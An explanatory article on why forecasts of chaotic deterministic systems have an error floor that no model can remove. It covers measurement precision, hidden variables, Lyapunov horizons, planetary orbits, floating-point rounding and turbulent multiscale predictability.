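# Forecast error that no model can remove in chaotic systems: hidden variables, short observation windows and limited measurement precision

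## What makes forecast error irreducible in a deterministic system

Irreducible forecast error is the part of a forecast's error that remains however good the model becomes. Forecasts of systems with real randomness, such as a decaying atom, unsurprisingly have some, but so do forecasts of many deterministic systems. A deterministic system follows a fixed rule, and its state, the full set of numbers the rule works on, allows exactly one future. Planets moving under gravity are the usual example, and meteorologists treat the atmosphere the same way when they compute a forecast. Irreducible error is more puzzling in these systems because a good enough model of the rule would seem able to reduce the error to zero.

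In the classic statement of determinism, published in 1814 in *Essay on probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and that can do the calculation. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought that human beings would always remain infinitely far from it, and he explained probability by the limits of their knowledge. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, so a probability expresses partly what people know about the molecule and partly what they do not.

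Henri Poincaré (1908) argued in *Chance* that even if we knew the laws of nature completely, as Laplace imagined, we could know the initial situation only approximately. In some systems, approximate knowledge of the present is enough to predict the future about equally well, but in others a small initial error produces an enormous one later. In Poincaré's example, a tenth of a degree more or less at some point determines which districts a cyclone ravages, and meteorologists miss this difference because their observations are "neither sufficiently comprehensive nor sufficiently precise". These are separate problems, since a thermometer may be too coarse or there may be no thermometer in the place that matters.

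### States, chaos and two example systems

The state of a weight bobbing on a spring consists of its position and velocity, which together determine where it will be a second later. Position alone is not enough, because the weight may be moving up or down. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, call position and velocity the "proper" variables of this system, and they stress that forecasters often do not know what a system's proper variables are.

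Edward Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) uses a system's variables as coordinates, so that each state is a point in a space and the system traces a trajectory as it changes. If the equations of motion are smooth enough, exactly one trajectory passes through each point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property "unique evolution", defines determinism as this property, and attributes much of the confusion about chaos to equating determinism with predictability.

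A chaotic system is a deterministic system whose motion stays within bounds while tiny differences between states grow exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 as chaotic, because although neighbouring numbers move apart exponentially, they grow without bound and never return near their starting point. A chaotic system has to stretch small regions of states and fold them back into the same limited space. Many chaotic systems have an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into and keeps revisiting.

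The simplest example is the doubling map:

x → 2x mod 1

The state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.30 becomes 0.60, and 0.60 becomes 0.20. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the point. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles with each step until it is comparable to the whole interval. The attractor is the interval, and the sequence from a typical starting number visits all parts of it equally often.

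Lorenz's own example has three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The classical parameters are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3 (Lorenz wrote r and b for ρ and β). The equations greatly simplify convection in a fluid layer with a warm bottom and a cool top. The variable x is the strength of the convection, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z is the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. Steady convection is possible at these values but unstable, because ρ is above the critical value of about 24.74. A typical trajectory spirals outward around one of the two states of steady convection, crosses to the other, and keeps switching between them at irregular intervals. During one circuit, a small volume of states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its size. All trajectories therefore end up on an attractor with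 no volume, an infinite stack of thin sheets within which neighbouring trajectories still separate.

Lorenz plotted each maximum of z, one of the three variables in his convection model, against the next maximum and found that the points lay along a single peaked curve. He idealised the curve as a map that doubles numbers below one half and sends any larger number M to 2 − 2M. In that map, a small initial error ε grows to 2ᵏε after k steps. He concluded that forecasting the weather far enough ahead is "impossible by any method" unless the present state is known exactly.

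### How the error splits in two

Forecast error is irreducible if no possible method can remove it, including methods nobody has invented yet. A few lines of algebra show when this is true.

Let X be the exact present state and Y the quantity to forecast, for instance the value of the doubling map four steps from now. Because the system is deterministic, X determines Y, but the forecaster does not have X. An observation measures some part or function of the state, nearly always with limited precision. The information set, Z, is everything the forecaster has when making the forecast, and it depends on which variables the instruments measured, how precisely and for how long. A forecast is any rule h that turns Z into a number h(Z), including a set of physical equations, a neural network or a rule of thumb.

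Probabilities apply here even though nothing in the system is random. They describe how often each state occurs when the forecaster has the same Z. For a system on its attractor, they come from how often the system visits different states over the long run. In a laboratory, they depend on how the experimenter prepares the starting states.

Write m(Z) for the mean of Y over all the states compatible with Z, with each state weighted by its probability. The error of a forecast is

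Y − h(Z) = (Y − m(Z)) + (m(Z) − h(Z))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. For a fixed Z the second bracket is a constant. The first bracket averages to zero, since m(Z) is the mean of Y for that Z. The product therefore averages to zero as well, and what remains is

E[(Y − h(Z))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[(m(Z) − h(Z))²]

where E stands for the average over all occasions and Var(Y | Z) is the conditional variance, the spread of Y among the states that share the same Z.

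The first term on the right is the error floor, which no forecasting rule can change because it does not contain h. The second term is the model error. A better rule could remove it using the same information set, and it is zero when h(Z) equals m(Z). *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (Zhu, 2026) derives the same identity for whole future trajectories of several quantities at once, presenting it as an established result and using it as a test.

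If Z is the exact state, as it would be for Laplace's intelligence, Y has only one possible value and the floor is zero. (Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a separate limit, in theoretical systems whose future cannot be known even from the exact state.) The floor is also zero if Z leaves the state open but all the compatible states lead to the same value of Y. It is positive when states that share a Z, and that occur with positive probability, lead to different values of Y. Zhu explains its size by imagining two states drawn independently from those that share a given Z. The conditional variance is half the average squared distance between their futures.

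Take the doubling map and an instrument that rounds to one decimal place. The reading is 0.3. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two states are possible, 0.30 and 0.33, and that they are equally likely. Over four steps they go as follows:

0.30 → 0.60 → 0.20 → 0.40 → 0.80

0.33 → 0.66 → 0.32 → 0.64 → 0.28

The forecaster has to name one number for the fourth step. Four candidates fare like this:

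| Forecast | Error if the state was 0.30 | Error if the state was 0.33 | Mean squared error | Floor | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.0692 | 0.0676 | 0.0016 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.36 | 0.0776 | 0.0676 | 0.0100 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.1352 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |

The last forecast, made by running the exact law forward from 0.30, is the worst of the four. It is worse even than 0.50, the mean of the climatology (the long-run distribution of the quantity), which requires no instrument. So "model" has to mean the whole procedure for turning the information into a forecast, including the choice of a starting state, and perfect equations do not guarantee zero model error. The best forecast, 0.54, is a value that the system reaches in neither case, because expected squared error is smallest at the mean. A forecaster who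 may state probabilities would do better to give 0.80 and 0.28 even chances, and bounds based on entropy apply to forecasts of that kind.

If two equally likely states lead to futures a distance d apart, any single forecast misses at least one of those futures by d/2 or more, and its expected squared error is at least d²/4. Here d is 0.52, so the minimum is about 0.068.

The same algebra applies to systems that are not chaotic. The weight on the spring also has an error floor if the forecaster measures only its position. After a time t the weight is at x(0) cos ωt + (v(0)/ω) sin ωt, where ω is the angular frequency of the oscillation. If the unknown velocity v(0) has variance s² at every position, the floor is (s²/ω²) sin² ωt. This floor never exceeds s²/ω² and returns to zero every half period. In a chaotic system, an ambiguity too small for any instrument to detect can grow as wide as the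 attractor.

Zhu tested whether a better model could get below this kind of error floor in a simulated heat-transport system that is also non-chaotic. Energy in the system travels at one of three velocities, −c, 0 or c. Zhu prepared pairs of starting states with the same energy and heat flux at every point, differing only in a further property of the velocities. Their energy profiles drifted apart, at first in proportion to t². A model with three variables recovered the hidden property from data, but when Zhu deleted that variable, refitting the rest of the model did not restore its accuracy. In 225 checks on pairs with matched inputs, the larger of the two errors never fell below d/2. Because this bound follows from elementary geometry, the checks test the computation more than the principle, and the failed refit is more informative.

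### Irreducible relative to what?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that people call outcomes unpredictable or errors irreducible without adding that such claims are "entirely conditional on information sets". In social science, for example, conventional surveys predict the course of people's lives poorly, while newer work with administrative records and children's autobiographical essays is beginning to do much better. An error that researchers had called irreducible may have come from missing data. Yan and Rahal therefore divide prediction error further, into error from badly measured inputs, error from badly measured outcomes in the training data, error from the approximate form of the model, and real randomness. They argue that only the randomness is irreducible, and that nobody can tell how large it is because nobody can know that the other errors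 are gone.

On that usage, a deterministic system has no irreducible error. The 0.0676 in the example above would disappear if the instrument showed one more decimal place. In *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos*, Caves and Schack distinguish unpredictable events by whether the missing information exists somewhere, in what they call an archive. A quantum measurement has no archive, but in classical chaos the initial conditions are one, and somebody could in principle consult them. They add that this is very hard because the precision required grows exponentially with how far ahead one wants a reliable forecast.

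The objection is right that "irreducible" is incomplete on its own. The floor, E[Var(Y | Z)], has no value until Z is specified, so "irreducible" is short for "irreducible by any model that has only Z". A complete statement of a floor also names the quantity to forecast, the lead time and the range of states that the average covers. Yan and Rahal's examples show why the first two matter, since a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections on, and whether someone will have a child is a different question from when. Once all of these are specified, the floor is a definite number. A larger neural network cannot lower the floor of 0.0676, but a better instrument would, so the distinction helps in deciding which of the two to pay for.

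The objection is partly right, because a forecaster may have reduced the error to its irreducible minimum without being able to prove it. This is a minor problem for the doubling map and the Lorenz equations, since the law is known and anyone can compute the conditional mean m(Z), at least approximately. For the atmosphere or a human life, m(Z) is unknown, and model error can be mistaken for irreducible error. Yan and Rahal write that it is impossible to know whether all the reducible error has been removed. They are mainly discussing open and changing systems, and their claim is too strong for a closed system with a known law.

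Not knowing a system's law is different from not knowing its state. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani sort forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows: both the law and the proper variables, the variables but not the law, or only a time series of an observable quantity. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, count both imperfectly known laws and uncertain initial conditions among the unavoidable sources of unpredictability. In the decomposition, however, error due to a wrong law is part of the model error, because a better model would remove it with the same measurements. The irreducible error comes only from states that the measurements cannot distinguish.

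Lorenz had already explained how that failure arises in the atmosphere. He defined analogues as two states so similar that observational error could account for their differences. If the weather developed differently after two analogues, no forecasting scheme could have been right both times, and he noted that this holds whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic. Analogues have to match only as closely as the instruments can measure, and they need not match at all where there are no observations. But if a succession of observations implies something about the unobserved features, whole successions have to match.

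Limited measurement precision, hidden variables and short observation windows each limit the information available to the forecaster. With limited precision, many neighbouring states give the same reading, and in a chaotic system, as Boffetta and colleagues describe, trajectories from those states go on to follow a great many different routes. When some variables are hidden, meaning that nobody measures them, even states that are far apart can give identical readings. For example, the position of a weight on a spring doesn't show which way the weight is moving. The forecaster works out the present state from an observation window of past measurements, and a short window contains too little history to distinguish between the states that fit the readings. Two measurements of the weight's position a moment apart would give its velocity, but only as accurately as the ruler allows.

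## How limited precision shortens a forecast

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact law of a chaotic system and measures every variable, but only to a few decimal places. The forecast then starts from a state slightly different from the true one. This difference, called the initial-condition error, grows exponentially while it is small, then more slowly, and stops growing when it is about as large as the attractor. By then the measurement no longer improves the forecast, and the long-run average is a better forecast than a single computed trajectory.

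### Exponential growth and the predictability horizon

In the doubling map, the gap between two nearby numbers doubles with each step. The map's Lyapunov exponent, the exponential rate at which this gap grows, is therefore ln 2, or about 0.693, per step.

Most systems stretch some regions of states more than others, so the exponent has to be an average. Boffetta and colleagues define it by following the difference δx between two neighbouring states along a trajectory:

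λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δx(t)| / |δx(0)|) as t → ∞

The difference must be infinitesimal, since a finite one would reach the size of the attractor long before the limit. By Oseledec's theorem, almost every starting state gives the same value. A system with three variables has three exponents, because a small sphere of states turns into an ellipsoid whose three axes grow or shrink at their own rates. An error in a typical direction soon lies almost entirely along the fastest-growing axis, so "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means the largest.

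An error that starts at δ and grows at the average rate has the size δe^(λt) after a time t. Suppose the forecast is useful until its error reaches a tolerance Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of the forecast depends only logarithmically on measurement precision. Making the measurement error δ ten times smaller extends the forecast by about 2.3 Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is 1/λ), no matter how precise the instrument already was.

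Each step of the doubling map drops the leading binary digit of the state and shifts the rest one place to the left. Suppose an instrument measures the first ten digits, which narrows the state to an interval of width 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The forecaster loses one known digit at each step and doesn't know the digits that follow, so no known digits are left after ten steps. The table gives root-mean-square errors (the square root of the mean squared error). The last column is for a forecaster who picks one state at random from the interval and runs the exact map from there.

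| Steps ahead | Known digits left | Width of the interval | Smallest possible error | Error of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00028 | 0.00040 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.0090 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.204 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.408 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.408 |

If the forecaster can tolerate an interval of width 0.25, the horizon is eight steps. An instrument with twenty binary digits is about a thousand times as precise and extends the horizon to eighteen steps.

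For the Lorenz equations at their classical parameters, λ is about 0.906 per unit of time. The variable x moves between roughly −20 and 20, so an error of 10 makes a forecast of it nearly useless. With an initial error of 0.001, the horizon is ln(10,000)/0.906, or about 10 time units. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold, to 0.000001, extends the horizon to about 18 time units, which is less than double.

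Lorenz came across this kind of growth by accident in 1961. To repeat part of a weather simulation, he typed in numbers from a printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer had used 0.506127. When he compared the two runs, he found that the differences had doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. The horizon formula gives much the same answer. If the variable ranges over about one unit, an error of 0.000127 must double 13 times to become that large, which takes 52 days.

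The formula holds only if errors of every size up to Δ grow at the same rate. It therefore overestimates how far ahead a forecast can reach in systems such as the atmosphere, where the growth rate depends on the scale of the error.

### Saturation at climatology

The error can't exceed the width of the attractor, so its exponential growth has to end. In the doubling map it ends abruptly, at the tenth step in the table. In the Lorenz system the average error of many forecasts levels off gradually, because some forecasts are already on the wrong side of the attractor while others are still close to the truth. After long enough, a forecast is no more accurate than a state drawn at random from the climatology.

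One might expect such a forecast to be as good as climatology, but its squared error is twice as large. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the climatology, Y the true value and Y′ the value from a single run. The error is

Y − Y′ = (Y − μ) − (Y′ − μ)

After squaring, the product of the two brackets averages to zero, because the two values are unrelated by now, and each square averages to σ². Therefore

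E[(Y − Y′)²] = 2σ²

A forecaster who always predicts the mean μ has an expected squared error of only σ². The single run varies as much as the real system, but at the wrong times, which adds to its error. In the last row of the table, the squared error is 1/12 for the best forecast and 1/6 for the single run.

Even with perfect equations, a single forecast at long leads has an expected squared error of 2σ². Half of this is the floor, which no model can remove, and the other half counts as model error. The forecaster can remove most of this model error by averaging an ensemble, a set of forecasts started from different states that fit the measurements equally well. At long leads, the mean of N independent runs has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/N), which is 1.02σ² for 50 runs.

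### Where errors grow and where they shrink

The Lyapunov exponent is an average over an infinitely long time, but a forecaster has to forecast from one particular state. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, gives two examples of how little a forecaster may learn from the average. In the first, the error stays the same half the time and grows fourfold the other half. In the second, it halves nine times out of ten and grows by a factor of 2¹⁹, about half a million, once in ten. Both have the same Lyapunov exponent as the doubling map, yet a forecaster in the second system would see long runs of improving forecasts before a sudden, complete failure.

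Smith prefers to measure how long an error takes to double from a given state. On the Lorenz attractor, this doubling time varies in an orderly pattern, and is several times as long for the slowest states as for the fastest. In one region, every small error shrinks. States just outside that region have very different doubling times, depending on whether the error doubles shortly before the trajectory enters the region or only after the trajectory leaves it.

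To see the effect on a forecast, Smith followed 512 states near x = 0 that fit the same observations. They spread out at first but had drawn together again by about time 0.4, so a forecast for that time would be more accurate than one for time 0.2. At about 0.7 a few of them crossed to the other side of the attractor, while most made another circuit on the same side. Later the states split more evenly between the two sides, and their spread exceeded that of states taken at random from the attractor. At time 2.7 the forecast with the smallest expected squared error would have been close to x = 0, where the system had no chance of being. The 512 states still contained a good deal of information, but a single-number forecast could not convey it.

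Smith concludes that the accuracy of real forecasts "need not reflect the Lyapunov exponents of the system in any way", while Boffetta and colleagues write that the largest exponent basically determines the horizon. Both can be right because they consider initial errors of different sizes. An initial error of 0.000001 in the Lorenz system takes about 18 time units to become large, during which the trajectory makes about 25 circuits. Regions of fast and slow error growth largely average out over those circuits, so the formula works well. If the initial error is already a tenth of the tolerance, the forecast succeeds or fails within a few circuits, and the starting state matters more than the average growth rate.

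### Bits lost per unit of time

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy measures how fast a forecaster loses information in all directions together, whereas the largest Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of an error in one direction. To define the entropy, Boffetta and colleagues divide the space of states into small cells of side ε, as if the instrument could report only which cell the state is in. They then count the sequences of later readings that can follow from a single cell. The number that occur with appreciable probability grows like e^(ht), and the entropy is the rate h in the limit of long times and small cells. Dividing h by ln 2 gives the entropy in bits per unit of time.

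Under Pesin's relation, the entropy h is at most the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, and in typical cases equals it. Boffetta and colleagues give an informal argument for this. A cell of states stretches in the directions with positive exponents and shrinks in the directions with negative ones. Only the stretching changes the number of cells that the states occupy. The shrinking does not help the forecaster, because the instrument cannot resolve anything thinner than ε, so a thinner sliver of states still counts as one cell wide.

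The doubling map has an entropy of ln 2, or exactly one bit per step, which matches the one digit lost at each step. The Lorenz system has three exponents, whose sum is the rate at which volumes of states change, −(σ + 1 + β), or about −13.67. One exponent is zero because two states on the same trajectory on average neither separate nor approach each other. The largest is 0.906, so the third must be about −14.57. Only the positive exponent contributes to the entropy, which is therefore 0.906/0.693, or 1.31 bits per unit of time. A thousandfold gain in precision adds about ten bits, which at this rate extends the forecast by 7.6 time units, the difference between the two horizons worked out above.

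Systems with the same largest exponent can also differ in entropy. Two uncoupled doubling maps have the same largest exponent as one map, and hence the same horizon, but their combined entropy is two bits per step instead of one. A forecaster who takes new measurements to keep the error constant therefore needs twice as much data for the pair.

### Planets and black holes

The horizon formula is well suited to the Solar System, where the equations of motion are very accurate and chaos is nearly the only obstacle to forecasting. In 1989 Jacques Laskar found that the inner planets move chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. He averaged the equations over the planets' orbits, which let him take steps of 500 years. Three years later, Sussman and Wisdom confirmed the figure by computing the orbits directly. Laskar (2012) writes in *Is the Solar System stable?* that an error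 of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

These numbers correspond to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. If it were exactly 5 million years, the error after 100 million years would be about 7 million kilometres, some twenty times smaller, but it would still reach 150 million kilometres after 115 million years. An approximate Lyapunov exponent is therefore enough to estimate the forecast horizon, but not the error on a given date. Later calculations give a similar or somewhat shorter limit. *A secular solar system resonance that disrupts the dominant cycle* (2024) reports that reconstructions of the planets' past orbits diverge around 50 million years ago.

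Astronomers can still estimate probabilities beyond the forecast horizon. Laskar and Mickael Gastineau computed 2,501 futures of the Solar System over 5 billion years, all compatible with what astronomers know about it today. Each took nearly four months to compute, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary by their institute in Paris, IMCCE. In about 1% of the futures, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one, the orbits of all the inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau examined 201 variants of that case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18, and Mars was ejected from the Solar System in five. Moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can turn a system that is stable for 5 billion years into one that loses Mercury, according to *Reduced solar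 quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025).

The probabilities depend on the equations of motion, however precisely astronomers measure the planets. When Laskar left general relativity out of the equations, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rose from about 1% to 60%. Relativity makes the long axis of Mercury's orbit turn slightly faster, which keeps the orbit further from a resonance with Jupiter. Omitting relativity would have produced a confident but badly wrong estimate of the odds, and a larger ensemble would not have corrected it.

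Three bodies of similar mass can be far more sensitive. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, released three equal masses from rest in 1,212 different arrangements. They computed each system until one body escaped from the other two, then ran it backwards. Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an exact calculation would return to the starting point. At about the accuracy of ordinary scientific computing, half of the systems failed to return. Boekholt and colleagues then repeated the test with ever smaller error tolerances, down to 10⁻⁷⁰, using a program that carries about 300 decimal places. The fraction of failures fell very slowly, roughly halving with every ten extra decimal places of accuracy.

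From this trend, Boekholt and colleagues estimated how precisely one would need to know the starting positions of three black holes, each of a million solar masses, that start about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, and physicists doubt that distances shorter than a Planck length have any meaning. Predicting up to 5% of these triples would require knowing their starting positions to within less than a Planck length, and they call these systems "fundamentally unpredictable".

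The estimate covers only triples with no overall rotation, and it relies on a law that nobody expects to hold at such tiny distances, so it is best read as a statement about Newton's equations. In those equations, a displacement of one Planck length can change which body escapes, depending on the starting state. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) examined a patch of starting states so small that neighbouring ones differed by 1/320 of a Planck length, and still found regular regions among the chaotic ones, where a disturbance of that size leaves the outcome unchanged.

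### Rounding inside the computer

Computers add further error because they store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after most operations. In a chaotic system, rounding errors grow as measurement errors do. Velichko and Pham (2026), in *When More Data Become Less Informative*, computed the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), whose Lyapunov exponent is also ln 2, in single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits, and in double precision, which has 53. Over the first ten steps, the two results separated at a rate of 0.696 per step, almost exactly ln 2. With the rounding error in place of δ and half the width of the interval as the tolerance, the horizon formula gives 23 steps for single precision and 52 for double.

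The doubling map fails differently, even though a binary computer makes no rounding error in it. Each step moves the binary digits left, and the computer fills the empty place on the right with a zero. Once the original digits run out, the number stays at zero. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, checked every single-precision number between 0 and 1 and found that all reach zero within 149 steps. In exact arithmetic, neither 0.3 nor a typical starting value ever reaches zero. *When Chaos Meets Computers* finds that the tent map, which Lorenz used to idealise the successive maxima in his convection model, fails in the same way.

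Boghosian, Coveney and Wang showed in 2019 that the problem extends to maps that multiply by another fixed number and drop the whole-number part. With an even multiplier, the computed long-run behaviour is completely wrong because each multiplication also uses up a binary digit. With multipliers that are not whole numbers, they found errors of up to 14% in computed averages.

A computer has only finitely many states, so a deterministic calculation must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself from then on, which a typical chaotic trajectory never does. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) illustrates this with 8-bit numbers, of which only 49 lie between 0 and 1, and notes that the longest cycles grow only as the square root of the number of available values. Single precision has about a billion values in that interval, yet its cycles are short. Velichko and Pham tried 10,000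 starting values in the logistic map, and every trajectory had begun to repeat by step 7,612. Two thirds of them ended in the same cycle of 4,344 values, and nearly a fifth stopped at a single value.

Rounding can distort long-run statistics, which matters for forecasting because climatology often comes from long simulations. Ah-Weng and Coveney started the single-precision logistic map from a uniform spread of values and compared the accumulated distribution with the exact one. The accumulated distribution was most accurate after 95 steps, then became about two hundred times less accurate because trajectories that should have stayed apart merged after rounding. An extra binary digit did not always help. The eventual error was about 0.016 with 23 digits and 0.097 with 24. Many short runs can therefore give better statistics than one long run. Reduced-precision simulations of weather and climate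 have nonetheless worked well, and Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that the enormous number of states in these models may protect them.

Velichko and Pham show how repetition can mislead someone who learns a system from data. They estimated the Lyapunov exponent of the logistic map without using its equation. For each recent history of five values, their program found the three most similar histories earlier in the record and averaged the values that followed. They used the growth rate of the forecast errors over five steps as their estimate of the exponent. With 15,000 single-precision values, the estimate was 0.685, close to the correct 0.693. With 30,000 values, it was 0.0002. By then each history had at least three exact copies earlier in the record, so the forecasts were perfect and the system appeared not to be chaotic.

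Converting the stored values to double precision made no difference because it could not restore the lost digits. Computing the record in double precision from the beginning worked, as did joining a thousand short single-precision runs from different starting values. Velichko and Pham add that an exponent near zero is correct for the computer's repeating sequence but wrong for the exact map.

### Shadowing

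If every computed trajectory soon departs from the exact one, it may seem odd that anyone trusts simulations of chaotic systems. Part of the justification is shadowing. A computed trajectory has a shadow if some exact trajectory, from a slightly different starting state, stays close to it for a long time. The simulation is then a poor answer to the question of what follows from the intended state, but a good answer for a state very near it. If the distance between the two starting states is smaller than the measurement error, the shadow is itself a possible future of the real system, and the computed run belongs in an ensemble as much as any exact one. (Smith applies the same idea to real observations, asking how long a model can stay close to them, which makes shadowing a test of models.)

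Mathematicians have proved that shadows exist under certain conditions, but not for every system and every length of time. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) retested a well-known shadowing result for the logistic map with a parameter of 3.8 instead of 4, and concluded that it did not hold on the hardware tested. The test used a single starting value, so it casts doubt on one widely used example more than on shadowing in general.

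A shadowing orbit can also exist but be unrepresentative. The computed orbit of the doubling map is exact, so it shadows itself, but it ends at zero, which almost no exact orbit does. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* therefore asks whether the shadowing orbit is "typical". This hardly matters for a forecast a few steps ahead, but it matters a great deal for a climatology, because the averages along an unusual trajectory can be wrong even if every point on it is right.

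### Why extra digits do not improve the measurement

For a forecast with a fixed lead time, using more digits solves the problem of rounding error. In the Lorenz system, double precision leaves an error of around 10⁻¹⁵ in a typical number, and the horizon formula gives about 41 time units before the error grows to 10. Rounding at later steps shortens this somewhat. Each further time unit requires about 1.31 extra bits per number, so a forecaster can compute further ahead by using more digits, as Boekholt and colleagues did.

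If the measured state has an error of 0.001, the forecast fails after about 10 time units. A more precise computer doesn't prevent this, because it still starts from the wrong state. Entering a reading of 0.3 as 0.300000000 doesn't help either, because the extra digits weren't measured. In the decomposition, rounding counts as model error because better arithmetic removes it with the same information set, while measurement error contributes to the floor that no model can remove. Measurement error already limits computations of the Solar System more than rounding does. *orbitN* (2023) reports that techniques for reducing numerical error make little difference to orbits over the past 60 million years, because their effect becomes noticeable only beyond about 70 million.

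Lorenz could easily have fixed his rerun. The first run was the truth that the second was supposed to reproduce, and the computer already held the digits missing from the second. If he had typed 0.506127 and every other number in full, the two runs would have agreed. A meteorologist who starts a forecast from a thermometer reading has no such record, and can recover the missing digits only by measuring more precisely.

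## When better measurement adds less and less time

Under the horizon formula, every tenfold gain in precision extends a forecast by the same amount. The formula fails in a turbulent fluid, where small errors grow much faster than large ones, so each further gain in precision adds less time than the one before. If the added times shrink quickly enough, their sum is finite, and better instruments can extend the forecast only up to a fixed limit.

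### How errors move from small eddies to large ones

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes. Wind shear or heating drives the largest, which break up into smaller ones, and so on down to eddies so small that viscosity, the air's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. In Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, the typical speed of an eddy between these extremes is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time, its size divided by its speed, is therefore proportional to the 2/3 power of its size. Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

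Turnover times vary widely with eddy size. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where eddies up to a kilometre across move at 3.4 metres per second and turn over in about five minutes. The smallest eddies in the same air, according to Kolmogorov's theory, are about half a millimetre across and turn over in 0.02 seconds.

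Infinitesimal errors grow at the rate of the fastest eddies, so the Lyapunov time of this flow is a fraction of a second. If the horizon formula applied, an error of a millimetre per second would ruin a forecast of kilometre-wide gusts within a second or two, although the gusts last for minutes. The opposite mistake is to assume that small errors grow no faster than the rate measured for large ones, which makes better instruments look far more useful than they are.

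Lorenz's 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, considers a forecaster who knows every eddy above a certain size exactly and knows nothing about the smaller ones. The unknown eddies disturb those twice as large, and after about one turnover time the forecast of these larger eddies is no better than a random guess. These eddies then disturb the next size up, and the error saturates at one scale after another until it reaches the largest. Lorenz concluded that the forecast fails within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz was describing this result, and not his three-variable model of 1963, when he asked in a 1972 talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

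If the error spends one turnover time at each scale, and the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, the forecast of the largest eddies lasts for

T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

however small the eddies that the forecaster can measure.

The factor of 0.63 depends on the energy spectrum E(k), the distribution of the fluid's kinetic energy over wavenumbers k. Larger wavenumbers correspond to smaller eddies. Kolmogorov's theory gives a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3). For other spectra, the turnover time scales as (k³E(k))^(−1/2), the only combination of k and E(k) with units of time, so a spectrum proportional to k^(−p) gives turnover times proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). The table shows how long the forecast of the largest eddies lasts, in units of T₀, for three spectra.

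| Smallest eddies measured, relative to the largest | k^(−5/3) | k^(−7/3) | k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 2.43 | 3.32 | 5 |
| 1/512 | 2.68 | 4.37 | 10 |
| 1/524,288 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 20 |
| No lower limit | 2.70 | 4.85 | no ceiling |

In the example of the lowest kilometre of air, refining the measuring grid from about 60 metres to 2 millimetres would add about 80 seconds to the forecast of the largest eddies. With a k^(−3) spectrum, by contrast, eddies of every size turn over in the same time, so each halving of the grid spacing adds the same amount of forecast time and the horizon grows without limit, as in the horizon formula.

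*Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) describes how Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow to derive how the error at each scale feeds the error at every other, rather than simply assuming one turnover time per scale. Whenever the error at one scale saturated, he held it fixed and let it keep feeding the error at the other scales. For k^(−5/3) and k^(−7/3), the time between one scale saturating and the next shrank by the factors in the table. He did not run the k^(−3) case, but extrapolated from the other two that forecast time would have no upper limit.

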